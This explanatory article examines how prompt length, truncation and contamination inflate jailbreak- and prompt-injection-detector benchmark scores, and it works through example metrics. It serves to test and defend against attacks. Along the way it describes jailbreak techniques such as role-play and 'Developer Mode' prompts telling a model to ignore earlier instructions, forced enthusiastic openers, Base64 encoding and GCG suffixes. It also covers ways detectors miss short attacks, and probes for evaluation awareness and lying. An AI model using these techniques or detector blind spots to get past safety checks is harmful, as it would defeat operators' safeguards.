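# How prompt length, truncation and train-test overlap distort jailbreak-detection benchmarks

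## What does a jailbreak-detection benchmark measure, and what is a confound in it?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce content that its safety training would have it refuse. A jailbreak detector is a classifier that scores each incoming prompt and flags those whose score passes a threshold, so that the operator can block or review them. Developers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts labelled as attack or benign. A high benchmark score means that the detector told the two groups apart in that collection, but not necessarily by recognising jailbreaks. In most collections, the attack prompts come from different sources than the benign ones and are often longer, and a classifier can use any such difference to separate them.

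### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected jailbreaks that people were sharing on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. In their opening example, a chatbot refuses a dangerous question when a user simply asks it, but answers in detail when a jailbreak text accompanies the question. The question alone is a harmful request, which asks for forbidden content without a jailbreak. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of jailbreak. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe, for instance by steering the answer to open with an enthusiastic "Absolutely!" Others put the request in a form that safety training hardly covered, such as Base64 encoding.

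Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to override the user's or operator's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it as the user, and indirect when it sits in a document or tool output that the model reads. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's own safety training) and an injection by its mechanism (overriding someone's instructions). The two overlap, but neither contains the other. Text that makes a translation tool write computer code breaks only the application's rules, so it is an injection but not a jailbreak. The "grandma" exploit, a role-play jailbreak, is not an injection when a user sends it to a model with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), because there are no instructions to override.

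Whether a sentence is an injection also depends on context outside the text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, the assistant should report the sentence rather than obey it. A detector given only the sentence therefore cannot determine the correct label.

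For a harmful request, a detector must therefore judge what the prompt asks for. For a jailbreak, it must judge whether the prompt is an attempt to get around a refusal, and for an injection, whether the text redirects a task that someone else set. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) uses separate yes/no questions for these judgements. The injection question refers to an "original task", while the jailbreak question refers to the model's safeguards and mentions no task. Meta's first Prompt Guard, a widely used detector, likewise had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* catalogue page, developers usually want to give users latitude and filter their messages only for jailbreaks, but filtering for both suits third-party content, where nobody expects prompt-like text.

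Some benchmarks mix up jailbreaks and prompt injections. Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 public datasets of malicious and benign prompts, and three of those with "prompt injection" in their names contain jailbreaks. *GenTel-Safe* (2024) presents a detector for injections and tests it partly on Shen and colleagues' 1,405 jailbreaks.

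Mixing harmful requests with jailbreaks matters because a detector can be good at catching one and poor at catching the other. In Fomin's tests, LlamaGuard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. ProtectAI's injection detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 73.6% of the jailbreaks. Their false alarm rates on benign prompts were similar, at 3.0% and 4.2%. If a benchmark counts both kinds of prompt as attacks, either detector can therefore rank first, depending on the proportion of each kind.

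### How detectors produce a score

Most published detectors belong to one of four types. One type, the fine-tuned text classifier, is a small language model that developers train further on labelled prompts to output the probability that a prompt is an attack. These classifiers need little compute and take only the text as input. Each has a maximum context length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors, nearly all of this type, with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters and maximum context lengths of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

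A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Fomin fits a logistic regression to the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B's final layer at the last token of the user's message. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with two detectors that use the model's internals differently. GradSafe matches a prompt's gradients against those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and MTK checks at each layer how a prompt's nearest benign examples interleave with malicious ones.

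Perplexity filters measure how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so gibberish scores high and ordinary prose low. These filters can catch the strings of odd characters that some automated attacks append to a request. Jailbreaks that people write by hand read like normal text, and *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) attributes the filters' difficulty in detecting them to their low perplexity.

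The last type is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. Liu asks the judge whether a tool output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not request, and uses the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first generated token as the score. A single model that Fomin tested with four phrasings of the question caught 11% to 93% of indirect injections and flagged 0.5% to 18.9% of benign prompts, depending on the phrasing.

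### Where the prompts come from

Jailbreak-detection benchmarks usually combine attacks from some datasets with harmless prompts from others, and very few draw both from the same stream of traffic. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) builds its attacks on harmful requests from AdvBench (520 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). For the GPT models, its benign prompts are 500 items from QNLI, a dataset of factual questions for testing language understanding. A detector that only recognized talk of crime would probably score well on this data. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) merges three sources, one of which contains 126 machine-generated jailbreaks and no benign prompts. It then splits the pool 80/20 into training and validation sets, so prompts from the same source can appear in both.

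Fomin's collection of about 105,000 prompts contains seventeen datasets, after he merged two that were nearly identical. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A feature that occurs only in one of these single-class datasets predicts the label perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with whether a prompt is an attack. For example, the all-malicious dataset Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password, and all its prompts share a system prompt that gives the password as "LIGHTHOUSE". A rule that flags every input containing that word would catch all of Mosscap, although the word doesn't make a prompt an attack. Such a rule improves accuracy both in training and on a test set drawn from the same datasets, an effect that Fomin measured by holding out whole datasets.

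Mixed datasets can still have this confound. Shen and colleagues assembled 15,140 prompts, 1,405 of them jailbreaks, and took the labels largely from the platforms. They counted every prompt on the website JailbreakChat as a jailbreak (79 of 79), while the much larger site AIPRM supplied 25 jailbreaks among 3,930 prompts. The labels seem sound, since three people checked a sample of 400 and agreed almost perfectly. But a prompt's source still strongly predicts its label, and so does any formatting peculiar to one site.

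The benign set, the harmless prompts used to count a detector's false alarms, needs as much attention as the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues use Dolly, a curated set of instructions; ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real chatbot users; and OR-Bench for difficult benign prompts. A detector can have a low false-alarm rate on one kind of benign text and a high rate on another. One of the injection detectors that Liu tested flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents.

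### From scores to metrics

The table holds ten invented prompts, five attacks and five benign, with the scores of an imaginary detector.

| Prompt | Label | Score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | attack | 0.97 | 540 |
| A2 | attack | 0.91 | 620 |
| B1 | benign | 0.84 | 60 |
| A3 | attack | 0.78 | 45 |
| A4 | attack | 0.62 | 480 |
| B2 | benign | 0.41 | 450 |
| A5 | attack | 0.35 | 310 |
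| B3 | benign | 0.22 | 120 |
| B4 | benign | 0.10 | 15 |
| B5 | benign | 0.05 | 30 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts flagged. Both depend on a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A1, A2, A3 and A4, so TPR = 4/5 = 80%. It also flags B1, so FPR = 1/5 = 20%.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The set has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one attack and one benign prompt. A1 and A2 score higher than all five benign prompts, A3 and A4 score higher than four each, and A5 scores higher than three. The attack therefore scores higher in 21 pairs, and the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84.

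TPR at 1% FPR is the share of attacks a detector catches when the threshold allows one false alarm per hundred benign prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues define the threshold for a false-alarm limit α as the (1 − α) quantile of the detector's scores on a benign calibration set, and flag every prompt that scores above it. With five benign prompts, a single false alarm is a 20% FPR, so a 1% limit allows none. The threshold must therefore be B1's score of 0.84. Only A1 and A2 score higher, so TPR at 1% FPR is 2/5 = 40%.

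Changing one score can affect AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR very differently. If B1 had scored 0.98, AUROC would drop from 0.84 to 19/25 = 0.76, while TPR at 1% FPR would drop from 40% to zero. The same thing happens less drastically with real detectors. *CT0* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.966 for a fast screening model on the evaluation split of WildJailbreak, a public jailbreak dataset. At a threshold of 0.3, the model catches 88.9% of the attacks and flags 6.7% of the benign prompts; at 0.2, it catches 95.5% and flags 16.2%. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so an operator cannot tell from it which rates to expect.

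Low false-positive rates matter because most traffic is harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, a detector that catches 90% of them will catch 90 attacks in 100,000 prompts. At a 5% false-positive rate, it will also raise 4,995 false alarms. At 1%, it will raise 999, which is still about eleven for every attack caught.

TPR at 1% FPR can depend on very few benign prompts. WildJailbreak's evaluation split has 2,000 attacks but only 210 benign prompts, so a 1% FPR allows only two false alarms, and one unusual benign prompt can change the result. Evaluators also often choose the threshold using the same benign prompts they test on. Liu does this and notes that it favours the detectors, since an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

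### Confounds and shortcuts

A confound is a property that differs between a benchmark's attack and benign prompts but does not make a prompt an attack. It is in the data whichever detector is tested. A shortcut is a confound that a particular detector has learned to use, and finding one takes an experiment, such as changing the property while leaving the attack intact. Fomin uses "dataset shortcut" more narrowly, for a feature whose predictive value depends on particular datasets being in the training mix. His plainest example is email formatting, which can indicate a benign prompt because one of his all-benign datasets consists of Enron emails.

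Length is the simplest confound, since a jailbreak usually adds text around a request and a classifier can count tokens. A length-only baseline ranks prompts using only their number of tokens or characters. In the invented set, this baseline also ranks the attack first in 21 of 25 pairs, matching the detector's AUROC of 0.84.

Truncation drops the part of a prompt that exceeds the detector's maximum context length, which is 512 tokens for the model described on Meta's *Prompt Guard* page. It mostly affects long prompts, and can remove an attack from the detector's input or leave only the text that the detector detects best.

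Contamination is overlap between a detector's training data and its test data. It ranges from exact copies to shared templates, which are reusable jailbreak texts that people insert different requests into. A detector can then give a test prompt a high score because that prompt or a similar one was in its training data.

An inflated score may be wrong for the benchmark itself, or it may be correct there but fail to predict how the detector performs in use. Contamination typically causes the first problem. The benchmark is supposed to measure detection of unseen prompts, but the score partly reflects prompts the detector has already seen, so removing the overlap can change the result on the same benchmark. A length shortcut typically causes the second problem. If the attacks in a benchmark are longer than the other prompts, a detector that relies on length does separate the two groups, and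 the score is reproducible, with no faulty items to remove. In use, however, that detector may flag a long contract that a user pastes in, or miss a short jailbreak.

Thresholds fail in this second way too. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of the curated, benign prompts in Dolly. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on which of four language models MTK was applied to.

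## How well can prompt length alone separate jailbreaks from benign prompts?

Prompt length separates attack prompts from benign ones quite well in some collections and hardly at all in others. The result depends on the ratio between the typical lengths of the two classes and on how widely lengths vary within each class. In some benchmarks, the benign prompts are longer.

### Lengths in real collections

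The usual evidence that jailbreaks are long dates from 2023. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as the regular prompts, so the regular prompts averaged about 370. The jailbreaks also grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. People may have been adding text to get past those safeguards, but the timing alone is weak evidence for that.

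Average length varies widely between types of jailbreak. Shen and colleagues grouped similar jailbreaks into communities, and the mean length in the eleven largest ranges from 328 to 1,122 tokens. The original "Do Anything Now" prompt and its close variants average 426 tokens. A more elaborate community, whose prompts tell the model to ignore earlier instructions and announce a fake "Developer Mode", averages 934.

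The 1.5-fold ratio depends just as much on the regular prompts. These came mostly from the same prompt-sharing platforms as the jailbreaks, so they are reusable texts that people chose to share, including long set-ups for role-playing games. Messages that people type into a chatbot can be much shorter. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used a set of GPT-4 conversations in which some user messages are just "continue", "ok" or "thanks". A benchmark that pairs Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks with messages like these would have a ratio well above 1.5.

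Researchers still use the collection. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a classifier on a public dataset whose jailbreaks come from the collection, and also takes 200 test prompts from the collection. Prompts in other jailbreak sets are probably shorter. According to *GenTel-Safe*, most of the jailbreak templates in its benchmark fit within 384 tokens, even with the requests inserted.

Harmful requests are far shorter. The 100 in JailbreakBench average 86 characters, about one sentence. If a benchmark counts such requests as attacks and takes its benign prompts from a source with longer texts, the benign prompts are longer than the attacks. The same can happen in tests of prompt-injection detectors. *PIShield* (2025) measures false alarms partly on long documents, which in one dataset average 11,214 words before it caps them at 10,000. When benign prompts are longer, a baseline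 that ranks the longest prompts first has an AUROC below 0.5. The confound is no weaker, because ranking the shortest prompts first turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, and a trained detector can learn either direction.

Changing the benign set can therefore change the length difference as well as the subject matter. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, changes from layer to layer. The detector separates harmful from benign prompts less well when the benign ones come from JailbreakBench. The paper says this is probably because many of these prompts sound harmful, such as a request for an email asking a user for login credentials, whereas benign prompts from another source, UltraChat, are mostly routine. But JailbreakBench's benign prompts are also single short requests, so the change may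 have removed a length difference too. Token counts for each benign set would show whether that is possible.

### What a difference in length is worth

A simple model gives the AUROC of a length-only baseline. Suppose that the natural logarithm of prompt length follows a normal distribution in both classes, with the same standard deviation s, and that the mean is higher by d for attacks. Take one attack and one benign prompt at random. The difference between their log lengths is also normal, with mean d and variance s² + s² = 2s². The baseline ranks the pair correctly whenever this difference is positive, so

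AUROC = Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Because the model uses logarithms, d depends only on the ratio between typical lengths. When both classes have the same s, the ratio of the means equals the ratio of the medians, so the formula can use a published ratio of averages directly. With s = 1, about two thirds of the prompts in a class are between 0.37 and 2.7 times its median length. A 1.5-fold ratio gives d = ln 1.5 = 0.41 and an AUROC of about 0.61, and a tenfold ratio gives d = 2.30 and an AUROC of about 0.95. These values are illustrative, since neither the normal shape nor s = 1 is a measured property of any jailbreak collection.

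Under the same model, the TPR at 1% FPR is Φ(d/s − 2.33), or about 3% for the 1.5-fold ratio and 49% for the tenfold one. Even a baseline with an AUROC of 0.95 would therefore miss about half of the attacks at that FPR.

Data on prompt injection show that the spread of lengths matters as much as the ratio. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), a study of the side effects of injection defences, reports text lengths for four tasks with and without an inserted adversarial passage. The inserted passages have a median length of 16 to 19 words, depending on the task. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the published medians and quartiles, treating the untouched texts as the benign set and using a separate spread for each class.

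| Task | Median words before insertion | Middle half of texts before insertion | Median words after insertion | Implied length-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 65 | 59–72 | 83.5 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 65 | 57–71 | 82 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 120.5 | 55.5–281 | 134 | 0.53 |
| Editing | 313 | 131–453 | 330 | 0.52 |

The extraction texts are so similar in length that adding about 18 words makes most of the altered ones detectable by length alone. A similar insertion is hard to detect this way in the editing texts because their lengths vary so much. A benchmark built from texts of similar length can therefore have a severe length confound even if the attacker adds only a sentence or two.

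The formula fails when lengths are far from log-normal, which is likely in a benchmark that pools several sources. Suppose half the benign prompts have 20 tokens, the other half have 1,000, and every attack has 300. Ranking by length gives an AUROC of 0.5, yet a rule that flags everything between 100 and 500 tokens makes no errors. A classifier with length as an input could learn that rule. Evaluators should compute the baseline from the actual token counts and plot the length distributions of attacks and benign prompts, because an AUROC near 0.5 does not rule out a length confound.

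### A measured baseline, and what a probe has to beat

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, studied how four language models respond to requests disguised with unusual characters. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and the 100 benign requests matched to them by theme. The harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the benign ones 73.8. Using character length alone to separate the two groups, they measured an AUROC of 0.654.

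An AUROC of 0.654 is high for a 17% difference in length. With s = 1, the formula would give only 0.54. To give 0.654, the spread s would have to be about 0.27, which is plausible for a set of one-sentence requests. Matching by theme made the two halves similar in subject but did not remove the difference in length.

Disguising the requests doesn't remove the length signal either. One encoding replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and leaves the number of characters unchanged. Another inserts an invisible character after every visible one, which roughly doubles the length. Both preserve the ranking of requests by length. The lookalikes raise the number of tokens per character about fourfold, but almost uniformly across requests, and a baseline that counts tokens scores 0.647 to 0.651.

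Zhang and colleagues conclude that a probe's score can support a claim only if it beats a length-matched null, the score that the difference in length could produce by itself. On these requests, a character count can do as well as a probe with an AUROC of 0.65, so that score doesn't show that the probe detects anything beyond length, even though it is above chance (0.5).

A permutation test can show that a probe separates harmful from benign requests better than chance, but not whether it does so by content or length. The evaluator shuffles the labels at random many times, recomputes the score each time, and checks whether the real score is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as well as to content, so a probe that uses only length will score about 0.5 on shuffled labels and higher on the real ones, and can pass the test. With 100 requests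 per class, shuffled AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.04, which puts the character count's 0.654 nearly four standard deviations above chance.

A suitable null preserves the length difference between jailbreaks and benign prompts. For scores that are AUROCs, Zhang and colleagues subtract the length-only classifier's AUROC, 0.654. For refusal rates, they shuffle labels only among requests of similar length. They first subtracted 0.654 from refusal rates too, which made no sense because AUROCs and refusal rates are on different scales, and the check rejected every such result regardless of the data.

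The corrected check showed that a length confound in the data need not affect the behaviour under study. Matching requests on length changed the main measure, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on benign ones, by at most 0.024 in any of the four models. The probe results were less robust. A probe for the content of encoded requests passed the permutation test on 14 of 15 encodings, but only two of those 14 scored higher than the same method did on encodings the model could not decode. Another probe, meant to detect harm, was withdrawn because it had been fitted on the requests used to test it. With the test requests held out, its scores across the four models fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, a range that includes the character count's 0.654.

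Reporting a length-only baseline adds just one line to a table. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports one for a related task, detecting from a model's weights whether its fine-tuning data included harmful examples. When 5% of the data were harmful, the average length of the training answers gave an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70, while the paper's method reached at least 0.98, so readers can see that length explains little of the result.

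### How length enters scores that never count tokens

Prompt length can affect a detector's score even if the detector doesn't count tokens, most clearly when the score is a sum. A prompt's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are all negative, so it falls roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Any other score that adds up small amounts of evidence without dividing by length will also drift as prompts get longer.

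In conversations, scores can also build up over turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares 750 conversations that escalate gradually towards harm with 132 benign ones. All have exactly three user turns, so turn count alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. A score for how far a conversation has drifted from its first turn tended to be higher for the benign conversations, because they changed topic more. At a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks, it also flagged 97.7% of the benign conversations. This result does not establish how much turn count contributes to drift scores on other data.

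Prompt length may affect gradient-based detection, though this is an inference. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* describes GradSafe as pairing a prompt with a compliant answer and analysing the resulting gradients. The gradient for each model weight is a sum of contributions from many token positions, and a longer prompt adds more of them. Comparing only the direction of two gradients removes the effect of their overall size, but a long template or a long harmless preamble could still supply most of the terms that determine the direction.

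The influence of prompt length on last-token activations is also an inference. These activations depend on all the earlier tokens and can carry information about position, and the last token's position is the prompt's length. A probe trained on attacks that are longer than the benign prompts could use this information. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) computes the cosine between the last token's activations and a learned "harm direction" at each layer. The cosine ignores the magnitude of the activations, but the learned direction can still partly represent length if the activations of long and short prompts differ in direction and the harmful training prompts are longer.

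*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* finds that its classifier can already separate jailbreaks from benign prompts in a model's early layers, and takes this as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after reading the input. Early layers could also encode prompt length and formatting, which could also explain the early separation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) appends short instructions to each prompt before reading the last token's activations. It keeps the alternative instructions equal in length so that the number of added tokens cannot explain a difference between them, but the prompts themselves can still differ in length.

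Perplexity varies with text length even though it is calculated from an average over tokens. Short texts give the model little context for predicting each token, so their perplexity is often high. Alon and Kamfonas observed this for single words and short phrases, especially in code, mathematics, misspelled English and other languages. Some one-word messages had no perplexity value because there was no earlier token to predict them from.

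Dilution is the other reason. Consider a suffix of 20 nonsense tokens with an average negative log-probability of 9, attached to ordinary text with an average of 3. If the ordinary text has 20 tokens, the overall average is 6 and the perplexity is about 400. If it has 180 tokens, the average is 3.6 and the perplexity is about 37. The suffix is the same, but a threshold of 100 catches it only in the shorter prompt. (The example assumes that the text before the suffix doesn't change how improbable the suffix is.)

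### A classifier that uses length openly

Alon and Kamfonas used length to correct for some of this variation. They mainly targeted jailbreaks from GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of odd tokens to append to a harmful request. They generated 1,407 such prompts from 67 requests, added 79 human-written jailbreaks, and combined these with about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources. They then trained a LightGBM classifier, which combines many small decision trees, using only each prompt's token count and its perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model.

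F2 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (another name for TPR), giving more weight to recall. The classifier's F2 score on the test set was 94.2%, against 87.2% for the best threshold on perplexity alone. Without the human-written jailbreaks, the scores were 99.1% and 91.6%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 test prompts that had a real GCG suffix, and its F2 scores imply at most a couple of false alarms among roughly 26,000 benign test prompts.

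Length helped because a GCG prompt is a complete request followed by a long suffix, while many of the benign prompts with very high perplexity were only a few words long. The classifier could therefore treat high perplexity as suspicious in a longer prompt and harmless in a very short one. The paper does not report a classifier that uses length alone, so the gain from 87.2% to 94.2% measures only what length adds to perplexity. All the attacks came from the default version of GCG, which starts from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks, so their lengths partly reflect that setting.

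The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexity was low, and many benign prompts had similar perplexity and length. At most 79 human-written jailbreaks were available before any were set aside for testing, which was probably too few for the classifier to learn to flag prompts in that range. Its excellent result on GCG attacks therefore doesn't show that it can detect jailbreaks in general.

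### Is length a legitimate signal?

If attacks really are longer than benign prompts, it seems reasonable for a detector to use length, as Alon and Kamfonas's classifier does. This is a fair reply to the objection that length inflates scores, provided that attacks are also longer in the traffic the detector will screen and that the detector still catches short ones.

Deployment traffic can differ greatly from a benchmark's benign set. In the log-normal model with s = 1, a length threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the benchmark gives about 5% if the median benign prompt is twice as long in deployment, and about 24% if it is five times as long. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's FPR on deployment-like traffic, along with its TPR for each attack family at a stated FPR limit. The FPR would show whether long benign prompts cause false alarms, and the separate TPRs could show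 whether the detector misses attack families that tend to be short.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) breaks down the results of injection and jailbreak detectors by prompt length and complexity. Some detectors succeeded on longer, more explicit prompts but failed on shorter attacks that still worked. No type of detector was best in every group. These results don't prove that the detectors had learned to use length. As the paper notes, short prompts contain fewer cues of any kind, so a detector that ignores length could show the same pattern. In either case, the short attacks get through, and an average over mostly long attacks hides the problem.

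Attackers also choose how long their prompts are. A GCG attack depends on a long run of odd tokens, so an attacker may have difficulty shortening it. The range from 328 to 1,122 tokens across Shen and colleagues' communities suggests that human-written jailbreaks are more flexible, and shorter prompts are cheaper to send. Prompt injections can be shorter still. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) assembles 125 injection attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break each other's defences, and matches them in length with 125 benign prompts. Every prompt in the set has between 8 and 45 words.

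## How can an evaluation control for prompt length?

Unlike the Tensor Trust set, most jailbreak benchmarks combine existing datasets without matching their prompt lengths, so an evaluator has to correct for length differences afterwards. Several procedures can do this, and each makes its own assumption. Many of the measured examples come from related probing tasks, not from jailbreak detection.

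### Scoring within length bands

The simplest procedure is to sort the prompts into length bands and compute the detector's score separately in each band. For example, an evaluator could split a hypothetical test set of 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts into short and long prompts, then score the detector on each group.

| Band | Jailbreaks | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 90 | 10 |
| Short | 10 | 90 |

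Suppose a test set has 100 jailbreak prompts, 90 of them long, and 100 benign prompts, 10 of them long. A detector gives every long prompt a score of 1 and every short prompt a score of 0. Of the 10,000 pairs of one jailbreak and one benign prompt, the jailbreak scores higher in 90 × 90 = 8,100. The scores tie in 90 × 10 + 10 × 90 = 1,800 pairs, and each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. If the AUROC is calculated separately for long and short prompts, every pair ties and it is 0.5 in both groups.

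The pooled figure is high because only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs compare prompts from the same band. Most of the rest pair a long jailbreak with a short benign prompt, and the detector always gets those pairs right.

Banding assumes that length no longer separates the classes within a band. A band from 500 to 5,000 tokens could easily break this assumption. The evaluator can check by computing the length-only baseline within each band, and narrow the bands until the baseline is close to 0.5.

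Narrower bands hold fewer prompts, though, and the scarcer class runs out first. In the example, each band has 90 prompts of one class and 10 of the other, so a random detector's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. A within-band AUROC of 0.65 would therefore be weak evidence that the detector works. The long band has only ten benign prompts, which is too few to measure TPR at 1% FPR.

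A detector can have a high AUROC in every length band and still flag long benign prompts more often than short ones. If it ranks prompts perfectly within each band but adds a constant to the score of every long prompt, its AUROC is 1 in every band, yet an operator who applies a single threshold to all traffic may flag most long benign prompts. Evaluators should therefore also report the FPR in each band at one common threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented detector that scores prompts only by band has a pooled FPR of 10%, but it flags every long benign prompt and no short ones.

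### Matching the length distributions

Histogram matching controls for prompt length by changing the test set. The evaluator divides the range of lengths into bins and, for each bin, counts the prompts of one class and draws the same number from the other.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied length matching to probes for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Jailbreak detection has the same difficulty, since its two classes also come from different sources. The test prompts came from three question-answering benchmarks and had a median length of 248 characters. The ordinary prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had a median length of 113 characters. Devbunova set 30 length bins using percentiles of the benchmark prompts' lengths, then drew ShareGPT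 prompts to match, which gave 1,076 prompts per class.

A probe trained on the length-matched prompts classified 98.8% of the benchmark prompts and none of the ShareGPT prompts as tests. Length could no longer explain this result, but format could. When Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT questions as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the prompts from a conversational benchmark as tests. Rewriting ShareGPT prompts in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect. The probe was mainly detecting the layout of benchmark questions.

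Some early rewrites partly hid this because they contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in. The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests, but the figure rose to 94–95% once Devbunova removed the answers.

Matching prompts by length doesn't equalize their format or topic. Two texts with the same number of characters can have different line breaks, headings and answer options, and a 400-token jailbreak about explosives still differs in vocabulary from a 400-token question about gardening. A detector could therefore still rely on role-play headings or words associated with crime in a length-matched jailbreak benchmark.

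Traces of whoever wrote the prompts can also remain after controlling for length. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filters and detectors, partly on plain harmful requests that a Mistral model had generated. A small Mistral model used as a filter detected about 97% of the harmful requests, far more than any other system. After another model paraphrased the 380 synthetic requests, the Mistral filter's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's rate changed materially. Waibl and colleagues attribute the drop to a stylistic fingerprint that related models share, which need not depend on length.

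Devbunova addressed the format problem by training the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The probe then classified all of the conversational test items as tests, but only 7.2% of the rewritten ShareGPT questions. However, the held-out prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise those sources. Testing it on datasets excluded entirely from training would show whether it had.

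Matching can also discard the longest attacks. Each length bin can keep only as many prompts per class as the scarcer class has, so no jailbreak longer than the longest benign prompt is kept. In the banded example, trimming both classes leaves ten jailbreaks and ten benign prompts in each band, which removes 80 of the 90 long jailbreaks. If the benign set consisted of short chat messages, matching would remove most of the long "Developer Mode" jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, and the matched score would measure performance only on short jailbreaks.

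In the example, collecting 80 more long benign prompts would be enough to keep every jailbreak. Weighting the existing prompts takes less work. The evaluator can count each of the ten long benign prompts nine times and give the short ones correspondingly less weight. This also keeps every jailbreak, but each long benign prompt then carries 9% of the total benign weight, so one unusual prompt can move the FPR by nine percentage points.

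Devbunova matched character counts, but the number of tokens per character varies between kinds of text. An evaluation of a jailbreak detector should therefore match token counts under that detector's own tokenizer.

### Padding with neutral filler

Padding keeps all the prompts and lengthens the shorter ones. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used it in a study of deception detection, another related task. The study compares a model's activations when it answers a question honestly and when it gives a false answer despite knowing the true one. The detection score, residual rank, comes from a matrix with one row of activations per token. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the activations extend along each of its main directions, then

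residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

A high residual rank means that eight directions capture relatively little of the activations. Length affects this score directly because the activation matrix has one row per token and can't have more non-zero singular values than rows. Any prompt of eight tokens or fewer therefore has a residual rank of exactly 0.

Nyoma's lie prompts contained a role-play instruction, which made them longer than the plain questions used as honest prompts. To control for this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts for 20 geography facts with repeated "Note:" tokens until the token counts matched. The AUROC was 1.000 before and after padding. The average residual rank of the honest prompts rose from 0.160 to 0.179. The lies averaged 0.238, so the ratio of lie rank to honest rank fell from 1.489 to 1.326.

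Padding thus closed about a quarter of the original gap, but the AUROC stayed at 1.000 because the two sets of scores still didn't overlap. Evaluators who use padding should also report the change in average scores, particularly when the detector is close to perfect.

The sample is also small. Even if the lie scores higher in 20 of 20 pairs, the true rate could be as low as 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. Nyoma reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁶, roughly the smallest that 20 pairs can produce. This rules out luck but does not identify what made the lies score higher. All the lie prompts shared one role-play template, and Nyoma cautions that a probe trained on such prompts may have learned the template instead of deception, a possibility that padding does not rule out.

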